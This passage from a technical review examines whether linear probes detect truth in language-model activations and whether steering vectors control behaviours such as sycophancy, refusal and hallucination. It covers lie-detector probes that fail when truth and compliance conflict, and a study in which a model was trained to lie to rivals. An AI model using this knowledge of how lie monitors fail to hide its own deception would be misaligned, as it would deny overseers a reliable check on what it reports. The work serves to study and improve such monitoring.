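| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

On TruthfulQA, the logistic regression probe beat its best baseline by nearly 20 points. On the other datasets it was close to chance, and asking the model directly was about nine points better. Testing the probe on held-out TruthfulQA questions did not reveal this failure to generalise.

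Training on many datasets removed most of the failure. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference of means reached 77.1% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, almost 13 points above the best baseline, but its advantage in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was only about one point.

The held-out tasks may still share a cue with the training tasks. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write some, so a probe could do well by distinguishing GPT-4's prose from the original answers. This cannot account for the whole result, because four of the eight test datasets come with their own wrong answers, and on those the difference of means averaged 71.5%, compared with 64.6% for asking the model.

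In three of those four, however, the correct answer is the most sensible continuation of a sentence or story, which has little to do with truth. On one of them, COPA, a baseline that used only the probability the model assigned to each answer scored 72.5%, slightly above the difference of means at 71.0%. The direction may track something broader than truth, such as whether a text fits what came before it.

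### Different tasks, different directions

A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, on subjects including general knowledge, biology and school mathematics, and used another model to mark each answer right or wrong. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the answer, then tested it on the other six.

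Probes for general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for two general-knowledge datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

"Orthogonal" overstates how different the directions are. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the width of the main model, have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so values of 0.3 or 0.4 would mean the directions have a good deal in common. The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because when several coordinates carry the same information, a probe limited to a few coordinates chooses among them almost arbitrarily.

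The transfer failures are harder to dismiss. A probe trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh did much worse than one trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then used the seventh task's own labels to find the best combination of the other six tasks' probes, and this also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. But a shared truth direction could exist and still perform worse than a probe that also uses task-specific cues. On average, probes from the other six tasks accepted 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, so a weak signal carried over.

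The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reflected the correctness of an answer it was given, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. When a model gets a sum wrong, it has often simply miscalculated, and its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. Probes for such errors probably depend on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which could easily differ between biology and arithmetic.

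### A spectrum of directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. On this view, a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions.

The experiments used five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. Some of this success may come from how the data were made. For four of the types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true statements and then turned them into false ones, often by adding "not", so a probe that detected negation would have an advantage on all four. Detecting negation would not help in the tests on insider trading and other deception, where the probes had some success.

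The probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model had changed its answer to a science question to the one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. In the second, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and the true ones were labelled as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on this second dataset and a probe for doing what the user expects should score near 1, so 0.55 suggests that the probes responded to both or to neither.

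A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The paper treats this as proof that a general direction exists, which is true in the narrow sense that one direction separates every domain. But a pooled direction can do this even if the domains have nothing in common, as the earlier calculation for four behaviour modes showed. The paper also suggests that the general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones. Probes trained without sycophantic answers had failed to detect such answers.

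The general part also has more than one direction. After finding the best probe for all domains, the researchers removed its direction from the activations and trained a new probe. Repeating this, they found five directions at right angles to each other, all with high accuracy across the domains. They then removed these shared directions and found others that worked in one domain but were near chance elsewhere.

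Training a model as a chat assistant seems to move sycophancy further from the rest. In Llama 70B, probes for factual truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers before that training and 0.62 after it. The same drop appeared in Qwen models only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

### Why ordinary cosine misleads

The same work helps to explain why cosines had predicted transfer so poorly. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. Coordinates in which the activations hardly vary can dominate an ordinary cosine. For example, the probes w = (1, 10) and v = (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but they rank every example identically if the test activations differ only in their first coordinate.

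*Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, or whitened cosine, corrects for this by weighting the coordinates with Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example it is 1. Real activations are less extreme, but the truth data had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

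*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compares pairs of probes trained on different datasets and tests the first probe in each pair on the second probe's dataset. Whitened cosine similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, and ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The pattern held in three models, at several layers, and for gender and general text classification. Whitened cosine always explained at least 93% of the variance, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

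They also derived the relationship. Let s be the gap between the two classes along the first probe, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and the classes are equally large,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

When the second probe is the best possible one and separates its own classes by a wide margin, the whitened cosine is close to

s / √(4 + s²).

For s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the whitened cosine is 0.45. For s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, where AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the whitened cosine.

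The close fit is less surprising given that the second formula is also the standard one for the correlation between a score and a two-valued label. If a probe separates the target data almost perfectly, it reproduces the labels, so comparing another probe with it is close to scoring the other probe against the labels directly. Whitened cosine therefore can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. The fit was looser, at 79%, when they used difference-of-means directions.

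The measure establishes that a low ordinary cosine between two truth probes is only weak evidence that they rank examples differently, so the argument for separate truth directions has to rely on probes failing to transfer.

### Truth and compliance

A probe can pass tests on new topics and on negation and still track something other than truth. Chat models are trained to answer correctly, so in most data the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated these two properties. In one example, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets, "(13)", while the wrong answer was in square brackets as instructed, "[11]". In another test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one.

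They also took true and false answers to questions such as whether the Earth is round, and placed both after an instruction to play a character who denies the facts. The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe trained on | False answer more probable | False answer follows the instruction | Both answers in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.982 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
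| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Chat statements plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The first two probes were trained on negated statements and did well when the false answer was more probable, but they ranked answers almost backwards when truth and compliance conflicted. Nearly all the other earlier probes also fell below chance on that test. The third probe was bound to do well on it because its training data, which also covered one extra topic, included the same kind of conflict. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because that data contained no characters.

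Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with probability or compliance, but scored 0.171 on the characters.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why fitting cannot solve this without suitable data. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on these conversations to find the truth therefore gets the same labels as one trained to find the prescribed answer, and the two are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

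When the listener is a rival, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The listener matters here in the same way negation did earlier, and the remedy is again to train the probe on both kinds of example, here those with rivals and those without.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma 2 9B model until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

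The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. Those wouldn't be available for training a monitor on a model nobody has caught lying. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Copying doesn't easily explain that rise, but no model lied reliably in that version.

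Aliasing makes the result ambiguous but doesn't determine what it will be. Probes trained only on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit.

In a final experiment, Jayabahu gave one Llama 3.1 8B model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each wording, the AUROC for truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a fifteenth wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording where the new probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986 on the same trials, and both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations. Most of the apparent effect of the wording therefore came from retraining the probe. Frozen probes can also fail, since directions learned when the prompt stated the bit scored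 as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it.

### The claim that survives

The evidence indicates that at least one linear direction in the middle layers of the models tested separates true from false short factual statements across topics and sentence forms. It can still do so when the model is instructed to say something false. There may be several such directions, and together they may be a sum of narrower ones.

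Evidence that a model has a truth direction does not show that a direction fitted to one set of true and false examples is that direction. The fitted direction can include anything that accompanied truth in those examples, and researchers have found cases where it tracked word association, the layout of a comparison or obedience to instructions. They discovered each of these only by building examples in which the other property did not accompany truth. The evidence that a truth direction exists is also weak for statements that take several steps to check, and probes trained on facts still do poorly on sycophantic answers.

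## Does successful steering show that the direction is right?

Steering provides the strongest argument against the charge of circularity. Suppose a researcher adds an honesty direction d to a model's activations, and the model then answers more honestly on questions that were not used to compute d. The algebra that makes d separate the examples used to compute it does not determine which token the model produces after the remaining layers process the altered activation.

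However, adding d to every negative example always moves their mean exactly onto the positive mean, because d is the difference between the two means. This would happen even if the examples had been labelled at random, so it doesn't show that steering worked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* plots negative examples before and after steering, and the steered ones coincide with the positive examples along a classifier's direction. The means would coincide along any direction. Evidence that steering worked has to come from the model's output, or at least from a later layer.

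For a small push, the change in an output score on input x is about

α d·s(x),

where s(x) lists how sensitive the score is to each coordinate of the activation. Steering works on that input whenever d·s(x) is positive, and many directions can meet this condition. Two directions at right angles to each other, each 45 degrees from s(x), both produce 71% of the largest effect that a vector of their length could have. Successful steering therefore shows that d contains something the model responds to, but this may be only part of d, and other directions may work as well. Since s(x) differs between inputs, the same d can also raise the score on one question and lower it on another.

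### Inputs that move the wrong way

Panickssery and colleagues had tested CAA on seven behaviours and reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first broad check of its effects on individual inputs. They used 40 datasets, most from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model wrote about behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they computed the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer and tested on the remaining 50%. They did this in a Llama 2 model and a Qwen 1.5 model, using a single layer in each.

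Every question offers two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues subtracted the other answer's *logit* (the model's raw score for a possible next token) from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the *steerability*. If it is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that input, and the input is *anti-steerable*.

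Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect, although average steerability can still look reasonable in such cases. In some datasets, including one about preferring immediate rewards, the inputs formed two clusters, which suggests that the vector affected two kinds of question differently.

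The position of the target answer explained part of this variation. Suppose the target answer is A for half of the inputs and B for the rest, and the slope is 3 for A and −1 for B. The average slope is 1, but the vector moves the model the wrong way on half of the inputs. This vector pushes the model towards the behaviour with a slope of 1 and towards the letter A with a slope of 2. Tan and colleagues found that the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction) worked better when the target answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", most vectors worked better when the target was "Yes".

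These effects appeared even though each letter was the target answer equally often in the training data. Balancing the letters removes their effect from d only if a letter changes the activation in the same way in every question. Even a direction unaffected by the letters could steer some inputs more than others, because the model's sensitivity s(x) may depend on which letter is the target. The letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" accounted for much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but little in others, where the cause remains unknown.

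Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions were usually easy to steer with them (rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). But a rank correlation would be just as high if every effect had halved, and the effects were in fact smaller on average. The altered prompts also kept the two-answer format, so a vector that only pushed the model towards one answer letter would have transferred too. Transfer tended to be worse when the added instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, which is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

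### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the same Llama 2 model on 36 datasets from the same collection. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

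They also built the vector for each behaviour in seven ways. Some versions appended the answer letter to the question, as in CAA. Others used instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and some combined these methods. The test questions always had the same format. All seven kinds of vector had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly the best. Yet the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, at which point the vectors are almost perpendicular.

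Sampling noise does not explain the disagreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on these experiments, reports that a CAA vector from 100 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. The comparison is partly circular because the 500 pairs included those 100, but the overlap alone would give a cosine of only √(100/500), or about 0.45. The vectors also differed in which questions they steered. Their average effects were closely correlated across datasets, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual inputs were much lower, and some were negative.

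Successful steering with one of these vectors therefore cannot show that it is the model's direction for the behaviour, because a very different vector steers about equally well. Both may overlap with something the model uses, or they may affect the answer through different mechanisms.

### Does separation predict control?

Among Braun and colleagues' datasets, those with wider in-sample separation were easier to steer, as were those in which the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reported the opposite for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of famous people. The most recent evidence, from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, supports Braun and colleagues.

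| | Braun and colleagues | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 36 datasets, one model | 38 datasets, six models | 50 behaviours, one model |
| Separation | Gap between means relative to spread | Squared gap relative to total variance | Difference between means, ignoring spread |
| Measured on | Training examples | Training examples | Training examples |
| Steering tested on | New two-answer questions | New two-answer questions | Free-text answers |
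| Outcome | Change in logit difference; share of inputs moving the wrong way | Slope of logit difference | Judge's score for the trait under steering |
| Result | Separation predicts both outcomes | Correlation of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model | Correlation of −0.045 |

All three measured separation in-sample and steering on other prompts. The construction of the vector therefore does not guarantee a correlation between the two.

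Part of the positive result may still be due to the length of the vectors. The effect of a small push is proportional to the length of d, and Braun and colleagues added each mean difference without rescaling it. In the thesis, the vectors for the most steerable behaviours were more than twice as long as those for the least steerable, so a strength of 1 meant a much harder push for behaviours with a wide gap between the means. The same objection applies to Bhattarai and Alhanai's slopes if they also used the mean difference without rescaling it. The share of inputs that move the wrong way is a better outcome measure, because for small pushes, lengthening d does not change the sign of d·s(x). Separation predicted this share too, so length does not fully explain the relation.

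Bas and Novak's result has other weaknesses. They measured the trait score under steering rather than its change from the unsteered model, so a trait the model already shows can score well even if the vector does nothing. In their tests at steering strengths from 1 to 20, trait expression rose and then fell. A longer vector reaches the decline at a lower strength, which could hide any benefit of a wider gap.

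It is unclear even how the paper measured separation. One passage describes the measure as the difference between mean activations, and another as the difference in trait expression between the positive and negative training examples. The regression slope (−0.055) and correlation (−0.045) together imply that the measure varied about 0.8 times as much between behaviours as the trait scores did. Because those scores run from 0 to 100, this fits the second description better. If that description is correct, the result is not evidence about separation in the activations.

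Bas and Novak give a further argument against separation. As they added training examples, the difference between the means shrank, but steering improved. The noise formula predicts the shrinkage, because noise lengthens a mean difference less when there are more examples. The finding is a good reason not to measure separation by raw length, but it does not count against measures that allow for spread.

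The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. They would truly conflict if the same scaled measure predicted steering on two-answer questions but failed on free text. The closest test of this found a modest relation on free text. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied 20 concepts in three models and had a language model judge free-text answers. For each concept, they divided the agreement among differences from pairs that shared a question by the agreement among all differences. A high ratio means that the direction changes from question to question. The ratio had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that score.

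Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, treat the dispute as unresolved and offer a geometric explanation. In their model, concepts overlap, so a steering vector always has a sideways component that mixes several of them. Researchers can estimate the size of this component, but they cannot infer from the difference between two activations whether it will help or hinder steering on a given input. If so, they could predict the average effect of steering but not its effect on individual inputs. This fits the pattern in the data, although Tan and colleagues could predict some of the individual variation from the answer's position alone.

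### What separation cannot detect

Bhattarai and Alhanai also tried to explain why separation predicts steering. They generated artificial activations with a known behavioural direction and many overlapping noise features, and computed mean differences from them. When separation was greater, the mean difference tended to recover the true direction better (rank correlation 0.91).

In this simulation, the noise features had the same distribution in both classes, so none of them could correlate with the behaviour. Real contrast pairs often contain features that do, such as the wording of the instructions, and these can also increase the separation. The simulation therefore shows that good separation is a sign of low noise, but it doesn't show that good separation means the direction follows the behaviour.

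In Braun's thesis, which compares seven kinds of vector, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences within pairs agree much more closely. For two of these prompt types, ten pairs were enough on most datasets to reach a cosine above 0.95 with the vector computed from all the pairs. But these vectors did not steer better than the others, even though closer agreement predicted better steering across datasets that shared a prompt type.

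A concept can also be present in the activations without responding to steering. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested factual tasks such as naming the country a capital belongs to. At layer 15 of a 26-layer Gemma model, a small neural network could extract the correct answer more than 70% of the time in all five groups of tasks. Steering in the middle of the network nevertheless had no effect, and it worked only in late layers. (The small network may have worked out some of the answers itself, so this does not prove that the model had already done so.)

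Billa predicted steering success with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and checks whether the correct token comes first. Across 24 groups of tasks with two possible answers, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. This suggests that some vectors steer successfully because they point towards an output token. Near the end of the network, for example, a vector can raise the probability of "Paris" by pointing towards the token "Paris", and this success is weak evidence that the vector represents a concept.

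### Questions of a new kind

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested CAA vectors on questions that resemble real use. They used Model-Written Evaluations to build vectors for nine targets: five personality traits, political bias and three safety-related behaviours. On held-out questions from the same collection, steering worked at moderate strengths in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

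They then wrote 540 new questions, 60 for each target. Half offered a choice between two options in ordinary language, and half were open-ended. One question asked whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. The 70-billion-parameter model rated each answer for the target behaviour and for coherence. Hao and colleagues concluded that the vectors made "no obvious difference" on these questions, apart from a possible weak trend at low steering strengths.

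The opposite transfer also failed. Vectors built from a single pair of written descriptions of the behaviour did not steer the smaller model properly on the multiple-choice questions, although they worked somewhat better in the larger one. A vector seems to work best on prompts like those used to build it.

The vectors may still contain something general despite this result. The topics, format and scoring method all changed at once, and the judge may have missed small shifts that a comparison of logits would detect. The published curves also average over all nine targets, which could hide a few successes. Panickssery and colleagues found effects on open-ended questions for some behaviours. Even so, Hao and colleagues' test is closer to how people would use steering than any test on held-out multiple-choice questions.

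Robertson and colleagues raise another objection to negative results of this kind. Many studies steer every concept at one fixed layer, so a failure could be due to a poor direction or to the wrong layer or strength for that concept. In their experiments, the best layer differed considerably between concepts. Layers where the differences agreed most were good candidates, and searching only the 15 layers with the most agreement reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2.

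But searching for the best setting brings back the problem of selection. Robertson and colleagues tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength for each concept and used the highest score as their measure of how well the concept can be steered. To show that a good setting exists, researchers need to choose one first and then test it on new questions.

### Freezing the settings before the test

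Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for CAA with seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each behaviour's questions fell into three sets, with 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy and 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility. The procedure was:

1. Compute a direction at every layer from the first set, and rescale the directions at each layer so that those for all seven behaviours have the same length.
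2. On the second set, find the layer where steering in both directions has the largest effect on the probability of the target answer.
3. At that layer, measure the model's accuracy at several strengths on three tests of general ability: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.
4. Choose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, provided that the loss of accuracy stays within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to meet this limit on all three tests.
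5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them once on the third set of behaviour questions and on new questions from the ability tests.

If no strength met the limit, the procedure left the model unsteered. If a setting failed in the last step, Raj counted it as a failure and did not choose another.

The effects on behaviour held up very well. Across 109 different settings, the average shift in the target answer's probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.945. The settings involve only 28 directions, so they are far from independent, but the near-identical averages show that selection inflated the results very little. This also makes it less worrying that Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer on the test questions. (Raj's null directions, which address a separate question about specificity, had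 almost no effect on average.)

The limits on lost ability were harder to meet. A setting passed if it still had a clear effect on behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three ability tests. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases at each limit.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Survived | Survived, of those with a usable strength | Survived, of all 56 |
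|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine passed the ability tests again. At the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 passed the ability tests.

The low survival rate at 1 point doesn't necessarily mean that steering did much damage. Suppose steering changes 4% of the model's answers on a test, half for the better and half for the worse. With 1,500 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about one point on either side of the measured change. A setting that does no harm on average would then fail that test about half the time. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. The selection rule adds to the problem. Stronger steering tends to have larger effects, so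 the chosen strength often only just meets the limit, and in some cases it will have done so by luck.

The three ability tests also missed some side effects. At the settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. This figure is imprecise because Raj used only 64 problems. The fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

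The correlation of 0.945 applies to new questions of the same kind, which are the least demanding held-out test. Raj therefore also tested other kinds of questions. For sycophancy, he built directions from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect went the intended way in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in nine. Directions with a clear effect on their own subject typically had a little under half that effect on the other. The frozen hallucination settings worked in seven of eight cases on two-answer questions from TruthfulQA.

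In free-text answers, the results differed by behaviour. Raj used 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 4, without telling it which answers came from a steered model. The table gives the averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
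| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose and fell as intended. Refusal fell when Raj subtracted the direction but did not rise when he added it. For hallucination, both adding and subtracting the direction led to more invented content, which looks more like general disruption than control of hallucination. Raj used few prompts and did not check the judge's ratings against human ones. The hallucination settings had already passed a frozen test on new questions, and most had also passed a second test on another dataset. In both tests, the model chose between two given answers, and neither result showed that the direction would fail when the model had to write its own.

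## Is a steering effect specific to the concept the direction is named after?

A vector can raise an honesty score on new questions without having much to do with honesty. Adding any vector of that strength might raise the score, or this one might represent something that merely accompanied honesty in the contrast pairs, such as a preference for answering "No". Null directions help test the first possibility but are much less useful for the second, because a null built from the same pairs cannot separate two things that always changed together.

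### What each null direction rules out

| Null direction | How researchers build it | Explanation it rules out, if the real direction does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | Independent random numbers, rescaled to the length of d | Any push of that length has the effect |
| Random within the main subspace | A random mix of the largest principal components of the activations | Any push along the lines where activations vary most has the effect |
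| Sign-randomised | Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, then average | Any average of these differences has the effect, whatever the labels |
| Random, equal disturbance | A random direction, rescaled until it changes unrelated output as much as d does | Any push that disrupts the model this much has the effect |

Random directions of the same length as d are the usual control, but also the weakest. If activations have p dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and d is typically about 1/√p, or 0.014 when p is 5,120. Nearly all random directions are therefore almost at right angles to d, and drawing more of them doesn't change this. If steering with d has a larger effect than steering with random directions, that shows only that most directions don't produce the effect.

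Equal length is also not equal strength, because a model responds much more to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions on how much they disturb the model's output on neutral prompts. They measure this with the *KL divergence* between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if steering changes nothing. For a small push of size c along v, it is about

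κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. If a random vector causes a quarter of the divergence that d causes at the same length, it has to be twice as long to match. With κ fixed, the change in the behaviour score is about

√(2κ) · v·s / √(vᵀFv),

where s is the sensitivity of that score to each coordinate. This is the effect on the behaviour relative to the general disturbance, which is closer to what people mean by a specific effect.

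### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues tested a CAA direction against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with three kinds of null direction, 320 of each: random, random within the top eight principal components, and sign-randomised. They scaled every direction, including the CAA direction, to an average divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 over 16 tokens, and chose the scale without looking at the behaviour score. They then measured how far each direction moved the logit difference towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions.

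They fixed two criteria in advance. The average effect had to beat all three null families at the 1% level, corrected for three comparisons. The seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, had to meet the same standard. This second criterion is meant to catch a vector that works on average but has the opposite effect on some questions.

The CAA direction had an average effect of 4.23.

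| Null family | 95th percentile of null effects | Draws that beat CAA | Adjusted p-value | Average effect | Draws with cosine above 0.5 to CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail | 25% |

CAA narrowly fails against sign-randomised directions. It would have passed if two draws had beaten it instead of four, and it does pass at the more common 5% level.

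The direction failed the second criterion against all three families. Its seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering made the answer clearly more sycophantic on about one question in twenty. The reported p-values imply that 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well. But a vector that did nothing would also beat −1.5, because it would score zero. This criterion penalises strong vectors whose effects vary between questions, so the failure is better evidence that the direction is unreliable than that it is mislabelled.

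### Why sign-randomised directions resemble the original

Sign-randomised directions are supposed to carry no information about the behaviour, yet a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the CAA direction. Luo and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let u be the mean difference scaled to length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. A sign-randomised direction is

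v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

1. Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ, which is zero on average and has variance Σ pᵢ² / n².
2. Its expected squared length is Σ ‖dᵢ‖² / n², because the cross products between pairs have random signs and cancel on average.
3. The cosine between v and u is the component divided by the length, so its typical size is about

A = √( Σ pᵢ² / Σ ‖dᵢ‖² ).

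The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't help. A² is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along the mean direction, so it is larger when the pairs shift more consistently in one direction.

In the extreme case, every pair has the same difference. A is then 1, and flipping signs can only produce multiples of d. Once the researcher rescales them, half of the null directions are identical to the real one and the other half point the opposite way, so no direction could pass the test, however specific its effect.

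Rescaling causes the problem because it removes a difference in length that is good evidence that the pairs share a shift. Before rescaling, the sign-randomised vectors in this example are typically only 1/√n as long as d. They are rescaled to match the disturbance because otherwise the real direction would have a larger effect just by disturbing the model more.

For the audited direction, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58, almost exactly that of a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. A uniform distribution would put 25% of the draws above 0.5 and 5% above 0.9, and the measured shares were 25.3% and 4.7%. Cosines between random directions in three-dimensional space are uniformly distributed, so the sign-randomised vectors behaved as if the activations had about three dimensions instead of 5,120.

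All four draws that beat CAA had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues stress that the p-value is still valid, because it depends only on whether either orientation of each pair would be equally likely without the behaviour. But a failure is harder to interpret, since it could mean that an unrelated direction steers as well as d or only that a slightly altered d does. They recommend publishing A and the cosines with any such test, since both can be computed from stored activations without running the model again.

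The overlap occurs at more than one layer. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, A ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 and predicted the simulated spread of the cosines (correlation 0.98). Both models are from the Qwen family, so other families could differ.

The subspace null also overlaps substantially with CAA. Its cosines with the CAA direction had a standard deviation of 0.34, close to the maximum possible in eight dimensions, 1/√8 or about 0.35. About 90% of the CAA direction's squared length must therefore lie within those eight components. Outperforming this family is thus more impressive than outperforming fully random directions.

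### How close a direction has to be

The 960 null directions also show how the effect changes with the angle to CAA.

| Average cosine with CAA | Effect, as a share of CAA's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Reversing the sign of the CAA direction reverses the effect, so the direction does more than disrupt the model. But a direction more than 70 degrees away from it produces nearly three quarters of the effect. Luo and colleagues also built artificial directions by mixing random noise with the gradient of the behaviour score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. The CAA direction's cosine with this gradient was only 0.15, yet artificial directions with the same cosine produced 93% of its effect.

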